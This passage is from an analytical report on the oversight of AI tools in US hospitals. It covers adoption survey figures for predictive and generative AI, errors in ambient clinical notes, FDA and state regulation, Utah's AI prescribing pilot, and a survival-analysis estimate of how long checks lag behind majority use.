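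Cost is a large part of the difficulty. Hussein's team reviewed 29 articles that propose ways to govern AI in health care and found that most of the proposals suit large academic health systems with data scientists on staff. Duke University's health system, for example, checks its models at several points before and after they go live, and had 52 models in this process when it described the scheme. A small hospital could not do the same, so Hussein's team proposed a five-level scale, from "Initial/Ad Hoc" to "Leading", that lets a hospital choose a target that fits its budget. The scale is new, and the paper does not show that hospitals at higher levels have safer AI.

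### Surveys of hospital governance

Trade surveys suggest that few hospitals have followed this advice. In 2025 the Healthcare Financial Management Association, a professional body for hospital finance staff, and the research firm Eliciting Insights surveyed 233 health systems. They reported that 88% were using AI but only 18% had mature governance and a fully formed AI strategy.

With 233 respondents, the 18% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, assuming a random sample. A larger uncertainty is the meaning of "mature", which respondents judged for themselves. In the 2024 federal survey, two thirds of hospitals with predictive AI had a committee or task force to evaluate it. The two results are compatible, because a hospital can have a committee and still consider its governance immature. Quoting only one of them can make hospitals look either careless or well prepared.

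Consultants and software companies that sell help with governance often publish surveys of it, and they benefit when a survey finds governance lacking. Hospital executives have reason to overstate their own checks, as in the federal surveys. These biases skew results in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. Health systems that answer a survey about AI may also be more interested in the subject than those that don't.

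Trade surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that use has run ahead of formal governance, but their percentages are too unreliable to date adoption or measure the coverage gap. The federal surveys are better for this, though they did not cover what hospitals did with the results of their checks. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, before they introduce a device, who has the authority to take it offline. Surveyors could ask hospitals who has that authority and when that person last used it because of the hospital's own monitoring. Executives would find it harder to give flattering answers to these questions than to one about maturity.

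## Generative AI in hospitals, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by mid-2025 about three quarters of American hospitals reported using generative AI. No other technology in the medical record spread so quickly. Hospitals use it mostly to draft clinical notes, replies to patients and discharge summaries. None of these tools had FDA authorization, and most did not need it.

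### From pilots to a first national figure

In April 2023 Microsoft and Epic announced that they would add GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to Epic's records software. UC San Diego Health, Stanford Health Care and UW Health in Wisconsin were the first to use it, for drafting replies to patients' messages. A clinician could edit each draft before sending it.

Ambient documentation, in which software drafts the clinical note from a recording of the consultation, soon became the more common use. The clinician usually makes the recording on a phone. Speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model rewrites the transcript as a note with the usual headings, such as history, examination and plan. The clinician then corrects and signs the note. In October 2023 the Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in northern California, offered such a tool across the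 region. The group reported in *NEJM Catalyst* in 2024 that 3,442 doctors had used it in about 303,000 consultations within ten weeks.

The first national estimate of generative AI use in hospitals comes from Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. They analyzed 2,174 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's survey, conducted from April to September 2024, and found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The remaining 43.7% planned to adopt it later, had no plans or did not know.

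| Type of hospital | Used generative AI in 2024 | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5% | 24.7% |
| Records from Epic | 48.8% | 27.1% |
| Records from Oracle | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| Records from Meditech | 14.3% | 33.9% |
| Major teaching hospital | 53.9% | 25.9% |
| Non-teaching hospital | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 38.5% | 29.2% |
| Independent | 16.3% | 15.0% |
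| For-profit | 6.5% | 51.4% |

After adjustment for other characteristics, hospitals with Epic's records software were about 22 percentage points more likely than those with Oracle's to be using generative AI or planning to. Independent hospitals were not significantly behind after adjustment for such differences.

Everson and colleagues also examined whether hospitals that check their predictive models adopted generative AI sooner or later than others. They counted how many of the survey's three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) each hospital applied to most or all of its models. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 28% of those with a count of zero already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those with a count of one, 55% with two and 40% with three.

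The team concluded that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to be early adopters. Hospitals that did one check were more likely to adopt early than those that did all three, but they made up under a tenth of the sample, and hospitals that did no checks were the slowest to adopt. The mix among adopters is more useful for assessing oversight. By the study's figures, about 23% of the hospitals that used both kinds of AI did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models, and about 47% did all three.

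These checks concern predictive models. A hospital can test a sepsis score against what happened to the patients, but a clinical note has no single correct version to compare it with. Neither this study nor its successor reports how many hospitals tested their generative tools, so the gap between use and testing is unknown for those tools.

### The 2025 survey and a misleading comparison

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzes the next survey, which 2,203 hospitals answered between April and October 2025. That year, 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI and 77% used generative AI.

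| Use of generative AI in 2025 | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Ambient documentation | 73% |
| Suggesting billing codes from the patient's chart | 45% |
| Writing messages for the patient portal | 42% |
| Writing discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Summarizing the chart when nurses change shift | 33% |
| Chatbot for patients | 32% |
| Writing requests for insurers' approval | 30% |
| Summarizing the chart when a patient moves between care settings | 26% |

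Almost every hospital with generative AI had ambient documentation. A hospital counts as a user even if only twenty of its clinicians have the software, so the 73% figure is not the share of doctors who used it. In one 2024 survey that Everson and colleagues cite, 21% of physicians used AI for documentation.

Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate and far above what hospitals' plans had implied. Both comparisons use figures that measure different things. The 2024 figure covers only generative AI integrated with the hospital's electronic records, while the 77% also includes tools that run separately. The 2025 figure for integrated tools is 61%.

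| Share of hospitals using | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI integrated with the records system | 31.5% | 61% |
| Generative AI not integrated with it | no figure | 68% |
| Any generative AI | no figure | 77% |
| Predictive AI integrated with the records system | 68.5% or 71% | 57% |
| Any predictive AI | 76% | 69% |

On a like-for-like basis, hospitals' use of generative AI almost doubled in a year, from 31.5% to 61%. Another 24.7% had planned to adopt it, which would have brought the total to about 56%. Hospitals' stated plans were therefore a fairly good forecast, at least over one year, and a single survey question gave early warning of adoption.

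### Whether hospitals gave up predictive AI

In the same table, the share of hospitals with integrated predictive AI fell from 71% to 57% in a year. This seems to show that hospitals abandoned the software, which would be surprising because it comes with the records system and costs little to leave running.

Two or three points of the fourteen-point fall come from a difference in denominators. ASTP's 71% excludes "do not know" answers, while Everson and colleagues include them, which makes the 2024 figure 68.5%.

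A change in the questions probably explains most of the rest. The 2024 question about types of predictive model covered only models integrated with a hospital's records. In 2025 a second question covered models that were not integrated, and 57% of hospitals said they had some. A hospital whose records screen showed sepsis warnings from an outside company's model might reasonably have counted that model as integrated in 2024, then reported it under the new question in 2025.

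The share of hospitals with any predictive AI fell from 76% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, but the two totals are defined differently. The 2024 total includes hospitals that merely listed a use for predictive models, such as scheduling, while the 2025 total includes only those that said they had such a model. In 2025, 1,605 hospitals said they had predictive AI, but 1,712 listed at least one predictive use. Scaling the 2025 figure up in proportion to the larger count gives about 74%, close to the 2024 figure. The comparison is still inexact because the 2025 list of uses added interpreting medical images.

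Data on the use of these models for patients support the same conclusion. In 2024 about 92% of hospitals with integrated predictive models used them to predict inpatients' risks. That is about 63% of all hospitals, or at most 71% if every hospital with only separate models did the same. In 2025 the figure was 70%. Hospitals almost certainly did not switch off these models in large numbers.

The finding that generative AI overtook predictive AI is therefore less secure than it looks. Counted by use, 1,758 hospitals had a generative use and 1,712 had a predictive one, a difference of about two percentage points before weighting, so the two are roughly level. Generative AI still caught up remarkably fast, taking about two years to draw level with models that hospitals had been using for decades.

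### Dating majority use

The midpoints of the two surveys are about July 1, 2024, and mid-July 2025. Linear interpolation between 31.5% and 61% suggests that the share of hospitals using integrated generative AI passed half in about March 2025. If separate tools are included, and they raised the total by the same proportion in 2024 as in 2025, about 40% of hospitals had some generative AI in mid-2024, and the share passed half in about October 2024. A reasonable working estimate is that most hospitals had generative AI by some point between October 2024 and March 2025, about two years after ChatGPT's release.

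Mammography software took seven years to go from approval to majority use, and it needed a new Medicare payment to do it. Generative AI had no such payment, yet Richwine and colleagues note that hospitals adopted it faster than they had adopted electronic records between 2011 and 2014, when the federal government paid them large incentives to adopt those records.

One reason is that a tool that writes notes from a recording needs little of the hospital's existing data. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used products from companies other than their records vendor, compared with 68% for predictive AI. After adjustment, very small, remote hospitals lagged by about eight percentage points in predictive AI but only three in generative AI, and the three-point gap was not statistically significant. Generative AI is therefore reaching the kinds of hospital that test their models least.

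### Why the FDA does not review ambient notes

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 2016 Act that exempted some decision-support software also excluded administrative support software and most electronic records from this definition. Vendors of ambient documentation software present it as clerical help because it records the diagnosis the doctor makes.

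This reading is reasonable for a tool that only transcribes a conversation, but a language model also selects and rephrases what was said. The next doctor may choose a drug based on what the note records about allergies. The boundary between administrative work and decision support also becomes less clear as products do more. Suggesting a billing code is administrative, but suggesting a diagnosis that nobody mentioned in the room looks much more like decision support.

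MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that companies were deliberately staying on the administrative side of this line. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, said most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" until the agency clarified its requirements. Some products for patients have also gone without FDA review. In 2024 the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative feature that gives users wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

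Federal privacy rules apply to the recordings these tools make, and some states, including California, require everyone in the room to consent to being recorded. Doctors remain liable for the notes they sign. But none of these rules requires anyone to measure how often the notes are wrong.

### Benefits and errors

Doctors are enthusiastic about ambient documentation mainly because it reduces their paperwork. In a study of 263 clinicians at six health systems, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an ambient tool. The study had no control group, and its participants were volunteers, who may have been inclined to like the tool.

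Effects on time are smaller. A randomized trial at UCLA, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, assigned 238 doctors to one of two ambient products or to their usual way of writing notes. Doctors using one product spent about 9.5% less time on each note than the control group, while those using the other showed no significant saving. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of their visits, so the trial probably understates the time saved by doctors who use them regularly, but it is a fair measure of the average saving when a hospital buys the software for everyone.

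Evidence on errors is thinner. The Permanente group reviewed 35 of its early notes, which scored an average of 48 out of 50 for quality. The group also described mistakes. In one case, a doctor mentioned scheduling a prostate examination, and the note recorded that the doctor had performed it. In another, a doctor mentioned problems with a patient's hands, feet and mouth, and the note gave a diagnosis of hand, foot and mouth disease.

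A sample of 35 notes is far too small to rule out dangerous errors. If one note in a hundred contained a serious mistake, there would be a 70% chance of finding none in 35 notes, yet the group's first 303,000 consultations would have produced about 3,000. Doctors also make mistakes and leave things out when they write notes themselves, so the AI's notes should be compared with theirs, which the sample doesn't allow.

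The main safeguard is the clinician who reads the draft, but clinicians can miss errors. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care doctors handled AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor corrected all four, and the doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. The result may not carry over fully to ambient documentation, because checking a note of a conversation one has just had may be easier than checking a reply to a message. Still, careful checking would use up some of the time these tools save.

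### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met on November 20 and 21, 2024, to discuss generative AI in medical devices. FDA staff wrote in their summary for the meeting that questions remained about how to regulate these products. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss devices for mental health.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper does not propose or implement any change in policy, according to the agency's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It contains 26 questions for the public, by the count in FDA Law Blog's *Regulating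 a Moving Target*.

The paper would rate a product's risk on two axes, what the software does and what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on the first axis. The first two examples below come from that summary, and the last two are illustrations.

| Position on the activity axis | Example |
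|---|---|
| Informs without directing | A score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke |
| Informs and directs an action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | A drug order that waits for a doctor's approval |
| Acts fully autonomously | A prescription that no doctor sees first |

The first axis would be misleading without the second. Software that acts alone may pose little risk if the worst outcome is a dry patch of skin, while software that only gives information may be dangerous if it leads a patient with chest pain to stay at home. But as Covington points out, the paper does not settle which functions are devices. It also does not settle how a position on the grid would translate into the FDA's existing risk classes or the evidence a company must supply. Most of the generative AI that hospitals already use may therefore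 fall outside the framework.

The FDA is also considering a different way to test these products before sale, a "competency-based" assessment modeled loosely on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Older software has a limited set of outputs, such as a mark on a mammogram, but a chatbot can receive almost any question and give almost any answer, so nobody can test every possible exchange. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that "competency" implies a general ability that such a test cannot establish. It wants the FDA to test each task the product is meant to perform. The Chamber has an interest in narrower tests, but it is right about what the test can establish, since a model that answers examination questions well may still fail to recognize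 when a real patient needs urgent care.

More consequentially, the FDA asked whether it could accept greater uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward. This makes sense in principle for products that change often, but it would weaken premarket review, which works, in exchange for monitoring that does not yet exist, since manufacturers still have no general duty to measure accuracy in use. The monitoring ideas may also require new legal powers, according to FDA Law Blog.

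The paper also covers companies that build devices on someone else's general-purpose model. The device maker would remain responsible for testing the finished product, but the model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information about the model with the FDA.

Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and the agency received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups argued that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The surveys support part of this argument, since many hospitals don't test most of their predictive models, and generative models are harder to test. But a developer can't see how carefully a particular clinic's doctors read the drafts, so clinics have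 to do some of the checking themselves.

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive. The agency had given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review, to a handful of such devices, including tools that draft reports on chest X-rays. It had also admitted some generative products to a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can supply a product without premarket authorization while they collect data on its use. One is Limbic's voice agent, which delivers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone.

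Formal guidance could be years away. Covington compares the paper with the FDA's 2019 paper on changes to AI software, which led to final guidance five years and eight months later. If the FDA takes as long this time, counting from August 2026, final guidance would come in April 2032. A single precedent is weak evidence, and the FDA began approving individual change plans in 2020, well before it had written guidance on them. It may likewise set policy for generative devices through the conditions it attaches to the first ones.

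### State laws and English guidance

States moved sooner, but on the narrower question of whether patients know they are dealing with AI. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, required licensed professionals, including doctors, to disclose when a person was interacting with generative AI. California's AB 3030, which took effect on January 1, 2025, requires clinics and hospitals to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human when they use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information.

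California exempts any message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. The exemption is sensible if review catches errors, but the simulation with planted errors suggests reviewers often miss them. The law also has no accuracy standard and does not cover ambient notes, the most common use.

NHS England, which then ran the country's public health service, published guidance specifically on ambient note-taking tools in April 2025. Under the guidance, software that uses generative AI to summarize a consultation is likely to count as a medical device, which the manufacturer must register with the medicines and devices regulator. Hospitals and general practices must also complete a clinical safety assessment before they use such a tool. In June 2025 a senior NHS official warned that staff were already using products that did not comply.

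The same kind of product can therefore be a medical device in England and a clerical aid in the United States. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because a manufacturer can register a device in the lowest British risk class on its own declaration, without an independent review. The safety assessment that English hospitals must carry out is the more substantial check, and American hospitals have no equivalent duty.

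The lags in the table below are measured from when most American hospitals were using generative AI, between October 2024 and March 2025. England's guidance is not in the table because there is no comparable adoption figure for England.

| Event | Date | Lag in months | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's disclosure law | May 2024 | −10 to −5 | Telling people they are dealing with AI |
| California's disclosure law | January 2025 | −2 to 3 | A disclaimer on unreviewed clinical messages |
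| Joint Commission guidance on AI | September 2025 | 6 to 11 | Nothing, as it is voluntary |
| FDA discussion paper | August 2026 | 17 to 22 | Nothing, so it does not count as an oversight event |
| Federal duty on hospitals to test generative tools | none by December 2026 | at least 21 | |

In two states, a binding rule arrived at about the same time as majority use. Whether to require a check that the output is correct is still unsettled. Such a check matters more to patients, because a disclaimer doesn't correct errors in a message.

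### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah also provides the clearest case of close supervision from the first patient. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot of an AI that prescribes acne treatments. Patients describe their symptoms to the software, which can issue a first prescription without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. The service starts at $4.99 a month, and the pilot lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

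Supervision loosens in stages, which Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every prescription afterward |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

On the FDA's activity axis, the software would start as a supervised actor and end close to full autonomy. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Renewals are less risky because a doctor has already chosen the drug.

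The thresholds are small samples for detecting rare harms. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, using the conventional 95% bound. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the bound is 0.6%. This is probably enough for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly mild, but it would be inadequate for blood thinners or insulin. The thresholds also count patients, so a popular service would pass them quickly. Permanente's doctors used their ambient tool in more than 4,000 consultations a day, and at that pace a service would reach its 500th patient on the first day.

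Utah could impose these terms because prescribing already required a license, so the company needed the state's permission to operate. A hospital needs no such permission to use software that drafts its notes, so no official is in a position to require doctors to check the first 100 notes against the recordings.

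## Estimating the lag from the clinical cases

Utah's prescribing pilot is unusual because monitoring was required from its first patient. For the other clinical tools, some checks came years after use began and others have not happened. Collecting the dates in one table makes it possible to calculate typical lags, though from very few cases.

### One table of dates

The same definitions apply to every row. An independent evaluation is the first large study by outside researchers. Professional guidance is the first known advice from a professional or accrediting body on checking that kind of tool in use. A binding rule is a nationwide legal requirement aimed at the tool, which for gated tools is the FDA's authorization. A monitoring duty is a general legal duty on manufacturers or hospitals to measure a tool's accuracy in use. "Open" means the check did not exist as of December 5, 2026, and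 "no date" means no reliable date is available.

| Tool | First use or sale | Adoption date and share | Independent evaluation | Professional guidance | Binding rule | Monitoring duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography software (gated) | June 1998 | Mid-2005, 50% of Medicare screening mammograms | April 2007 | By January 2024 | June 1998 | Open |
| HeartFlow (gated) | November 2014 | No date | No date | By January 2024 | November 2014 | Open |
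| Viz.ai (gated) | February 2018 | No date | No date | By January 2024 | February 2018 | Open |
| IDx-DR (gated) | April 2018 | Mid-2023, probably under 1% of people with diabetes | No date | No date | April 2018 | Open |
| Utah's acne prescriber (gated by the state) | October 2026 | Not yet | Open | No date | October 2026, Utah only | October 2026, Utah only |
| Epic's sepsis model (ungated) | 2018 | August 2025, about a third of hospitals | June 2021 | September 2025 | January 2025 | Open |
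| Predictive AI in general (ungated) | No date | Mid-2020 to mid-2023, 50% of hospitals | No date | September 2025 | January 2025 | Open |
| Generative AI (ungated) | November 2022 | October 2024 to March 2025, 50% of hospitals | 2025 | September 2025 | Open | Open |

Several entries are judgment calls. The evaluation of generative AI is the randomized trial at UCLA, which measured the time doctors saved, not the accuracy of their notes. California's and Utah's disclosure laws are not counted here as a binding rule on generative AI because they cover only those states. The rule dated January 2025 is the transparency requirement for predictive tools, which ends on December 28, 2026.

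Only three rows have a date for majority use: mammography software, predictive AI and generative AI. Any lag measured from majority use is therefore based on three tools, only one of which is gated. Epic's sepsis model is a predictive AI product, so including both in the same calculation would count some hospitals twice.

### Lags by type of check

The two hospital surveys give a range of dates for majority use of each type of AI. The calculations below use the midpoints, the start of 2022 for predictive AI and the start of 2025 for generative AI. Using either end of the ranges would change the predictive lags by about 18 months and the generative lags by about three months.

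| Check | Mammography software | Predictive AI | Generative AI | Median lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | 1.8 | no date | 0.5 | about 1 (two cases) |
| Professional guidance | at most 18.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.7 (three cases) |
| Binding rule | −7.0 | 3.0 | at least 1.9 | 1.9 to 3.0 (three cases, one open) |
| Monitoring duty | at least 21.4 | at least 4.9 | at least 1.9 | at least 4.9 (three cases, all open) |

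The median lag for binding rules is a range, 1.9 to 3.0 years, because one of the three cases, generative AI, has no federal rule yet. If a rule arrived tomorrow, its lag would be 1.9 years, which would be the median. If it arrives more than 3.0 years after majority use, the median will be predictive AI's lag of 3.0 years.

The spread matters more than the medians. Known lags for professional guidance range from under a year to perhaps 18.5 years, and those for binding rules range from seven years before majority use to three years after it. The 18.5-year lag, for mammography software, is an upper limit because radiologists or physicists may have issued advice before January 2024. The median for guidance would still be 3.7 years unless that advice came before early 2009.

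If the lag to independent evaluation is measured from first sale, the sepsis model can be included as a third case, because its release date is known. The lags are then 8.8 years for mammography software, about 3 years for the sepsis model and about 2.6 years for generative AI, counted from ChatGPT's release.

The mammography dates are also less certain than they look. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that use on digital screening mammograms rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. A straight line between those figures puts majority use in 2008, three years later than the Medicare estimate and more than a year after the 2007 study. The Medicare series is the better guide because it has more data points and includes film, which most clinics still used in 2003. But whether a lag is positive or negative can depend on which patients an analyst counts.

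### Why open cases matter

Averaging only the cases in which the check has arrived underestimates the lag, because it leaves out the cases still waiting, which tend to have longer lags. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) call these cases censored and explain the usual remedy, the Kaplan-Meier method, in *Survival Analysis Part I*.

The method estimates a survival curve, which here is the share of cases still waiting for a check at a given time after majority use. The curve starts at 1 and changes only when a check arrives. At each arrival, the analyst multiplies the current share by (1 − d/n), where n is the number of cases still waiting just before that moment and d is the number whose checks arrive then. An open case counts in n for as long as it has been observed and then drops out, so the estimate reflects that its lag is at least that long. The median is the time at which the curve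 first falls to 0.5 or below.

Across the three tools, ten waits began at majority use. Six have ended, after 0.5, 0.7, 1.8, 3.0, 3.7 and 18.5 years (using the latest possible date for guidance on mammography software). Four are still open, at 1.9, 1.9, 4.9 and 21.4 years so far. The count excludes the FDA's approval of mammography software, which came before majority use.

| Years since majority use | What happened | Waits just before | Share still waiting |
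|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Trial of generative AI | 10 | 1 × 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 0.7 | Guidance covering generative AI | 9 | 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 |
| 1.8 | Study of mammography software | 8 | 0.80 × 7/8 = 0.70 |
| 1.9 | Two open waits for generative AI drop out | 7 | 0.70 |
| 3.0 | Transparency rule for predictive AI | 5 | 0.70 × 4/5 = 0.56 |
| 3.7 | Guidance covering predictive AI | 4 | 0.56 × 3/4 = 0.42 |
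| 4.9 | Open wait for predictive AI drops out | 3 | 0.42 |
| 18.5 | Guidance covering mammography software | 2 | 0.42 × 1/2 = 0.21 |
| 21.4 | Open wait for mammography software drops out | 1 | 0.21 |

The median wait is 3.7 years, where the curve passes 0.5. The six finished waits alone have a median of 2.4 years, about a third shorter. Treating the four open waits as if they had ended today gives a median of about 2.5 years, which is still too short.

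The median lag of 3.7 years is sensitive to how one case is dated. Evidence on whether mammography software helped find cancer became adequate in 2015, and dating the software's evaluation to that year lengthens its lag from 1.8 years to 10.2. The curve then stands at 0.53 after 3.7 years and does not pass 0.5 until 10.2 years, so this one defensible change nearly triples the median. The median stays at 3.7 years if generative AI is treated as still unevaluated, on the grounds that the UCLA trial did not test accuracy, or if majority use of mammography software is moved to 2008.

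The ten waits are not independent, because they come from only three tools, and a single document, the Joint Commission's guidance of September 2025, ended two of the waits. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share still waiting after 3.7 years would run from about 7% to 77%.

The method also assumes that an open case is as likely to end soon as any other case that has lasted as long. Clark and colleagues warn that standard methods are not valid when this assumption fails, as when patients leave a drug trial because the drug is making them ill. It probably fails here too, because three of the four open cases are waiting for monitoring duties, and regulators have not yet imposed such a duty nationally on any of these tools. The true median is therefore probably longer than 3.7 years. The calculation also treats a check as permanent once it is in place, so it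 does not account for the transparency rule ending after less than two years.

### Gated and ungated tools

Three of the ten waits are for mammography software, the only gated tool with a date for majority use, and seven are for ungated tools. The median wait is 18.5 years for mammography software and 3.0 years for the ungated tools. This may suggest that later checks come sooner when the FDA has not reviewed a product.

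Most of the difference comes from how long ago the tools reached majority use. Mammography software did so in 2005 and has had 21 years to build up long lags, while predictive AI has had about five and generative AI two, so no ungated tool could have an 18-year lag yet. It is fairer to compare the tools at the same age. At 4.9 years after majority use, mammography software had received one of its three later checks for certain, and predictive AI had received two of its three. That difference is much smaller, and it is based on only one tool on each side.

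The four FDA-authorized products could not legally be sold in the United States before authorization, so a median lag for authorization would only reflect that requirement.

None of the four cases has yet led to a monitoring duty. The wait since first sale is 28.4 years for mammography software, 12.0 for HeartFlow, 8.8 for Viz.ai and 8.7 for IDx-DR. With no duties imposed, the survival curve never falls and so has no median, but a long wait still limits how likely a duty can be. If the chance of a duty arriving were the same every year, 28.4 years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, any chance above about 10.5% a year. At that rate, the median wait would be 6.6 years.

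One FDA rule could end all four waits on the same day, so they count as one case, and the weaker lower limit on the median is the appropriate one. Treating them as separate cases would give a total wait of 57.9 years and raise that limit to 13.4 years. Under the weaker limit, the American record is consistent with a monitoring duty that typically takes seven years to arrive and also with one that never arrives.

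### When the clock starts for generative AI

The length of the wait for a binding FDA rule on generative AI depends on the starting point. The earliest plausible one is ChatGPT's release, but almost no hospitals used it for clinical work then. A later one is the midpoint of the 2024 survey, when 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI integrated with their records.

| Starting point for generative AI | Wait so far | Median for the two ungated tools | Median of all ten waits |
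|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 48 months | at least 3.5 years | 3.7 years |
| Survey midpoint, July 2024 | 29 months | at least 2.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Majority use, about January 2025 | 23 months | at least 2.5 years | 3.7 years |

The third column is the median lag to a binding rule for predictive and generative AI. With only two cases, the median is their average, and it lengthens by more than nine months if the starting point moves from the 2024 survey to ChatGPT's release. The median of all ten waits doesn't change, but it is less robust than that suggests. With ChatGPT's release as the starting point, the curve falls to exactly 0.5 at 3.7 years and stays there until 18.5. One more open wait of four years would lift that stretch above 0.5 and move the median to 18.5 years.

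The 3.5-year figure also mixes two kinds of lag, because it counts from release for generative AI and from majority use for predictive AI. Counting both from release is more consistent. The transparency rule came about six and a half years after the release of Epic's sepsis model, and generative AI has gone four years without binding rules so far, so the median lag is at least five and a quarter years. This figure is better for forecasting how long a new technology goes without binding rules after its launch, while the figure of at least 2.5 years is better for estimating how long most hospitals use a tool without them.

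### Lag and coverage gap

The table sets the lags of four events beside the coverage gap at about the same time.

| Event | Lag from majority use, in months | Coverage gap at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of mammography software, June 1998 | −84 | 0% of users lacked FDA approval |
| FDA guidance on decision support, September 2022 | −9 to 27 | 100% of hospitals using Epic's sepsis model lacked FDA authorization |
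| Transparency rule for predictive tools, January 2025 | 18 to 54 | 43% to 47% of hospitals with predictive AI had not tested most models for bias |
| Joint Commission guidance, September 2025 | 6 to 11 for generative AI | Unknown |

The 2022 guidance is the clearest example of how a lag can mislead. It came out at about the time predictive AI reached majority use, but hospitals kept using Epic's model without authorization, so the coverage gap for authorization stayed at 100%.

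The range for bias testing comes from two analyses of the 2024 hospital survey. ONC's gives 43%, while Everson and colleagues' gives 47%, probably because they also counted hospitals whose models are not integrated with their records. Everson and colleagues likewise found less monitoring after a model goes live, 53% against ONC's 58%. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that most hospitals that monitor their models lack continuous drift detection, so the real gap in monitoring is larger than either figure implies.

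Coverage gaps can also shrink before a rule takes effect, as the gap in bias testing did between 2023 and 2024. A forecaster looking only at the lag would see no oversight until January 2025. The coverage gap shows that hospitals were improving their own checks before then, and how many still had not.

The coverage gap is therefore a better measure of how much unmonitored use there is, while the lag is a better guide to when governments act. A long lag matters little if hardly anyone uses the tool. IDx-DR has gone 8.7 years without a monitoring duty, but if it reached at most 1% of people with diabetes throughout, that is less than 0.09 years of unmonitored use per eligible person. Generative AI has gone 1.9 years without such a duty in at least half of hospitals, or about 0.95 years per hospital. The comparison is crude because one figure is per patient and the other per hospital, but generative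 AI has roughly ten times the unmonitored use despite its much shorter lag.

The coverage gap is known for only one kind of tool, and only in two years, while dates exist for every kind. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* recommends tracking coverage alongside the time institutions take to respond. If surveyors had done this from the start, they would have settled much of the uncertainty about medical AI.

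### Other attempts to measure regulatory lag

Branwen's estimates came from a handful of cases, but much larger datasets exist for medicines. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records and the medical literature for drugs that companies or regulators had taken off the market because of suspected side effects. The table gives median intervals in years, with the range covering the middle half of drugs in parentheses.

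| Interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The study found that newer drugs had shorter intervals from launch to withdrawal. Part of that decrease is because the data end in 2013. A drug launched in 2003 could be included only if it was withdrawn within ten years, while one launched in 1953 had sixty. Drugs whose first report came early were not withdrawn any sooner after that report.

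For 71% of the withdrawn drugs, the best evidence was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. Only about 6% of authorized AI devices had such a report in the FDA's database. Regulators may therefore take longer to learn of a fault in an AI tool than of a drug's dangerous side effect.

The dataset also includes only withdrawn drugs. *How safe are new drugs?* followed all 528 new active substances that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009, and companies or regulators withdrew only 22 of them (4.2%). Most of the rest presumably deserved to stay on sale, so the lack of a withdrawal is often a good outcome, unlike the lack of a check on an AI tool. Still, the 18-year median measures only how long withdrawals took when they happened, not how likely they were.

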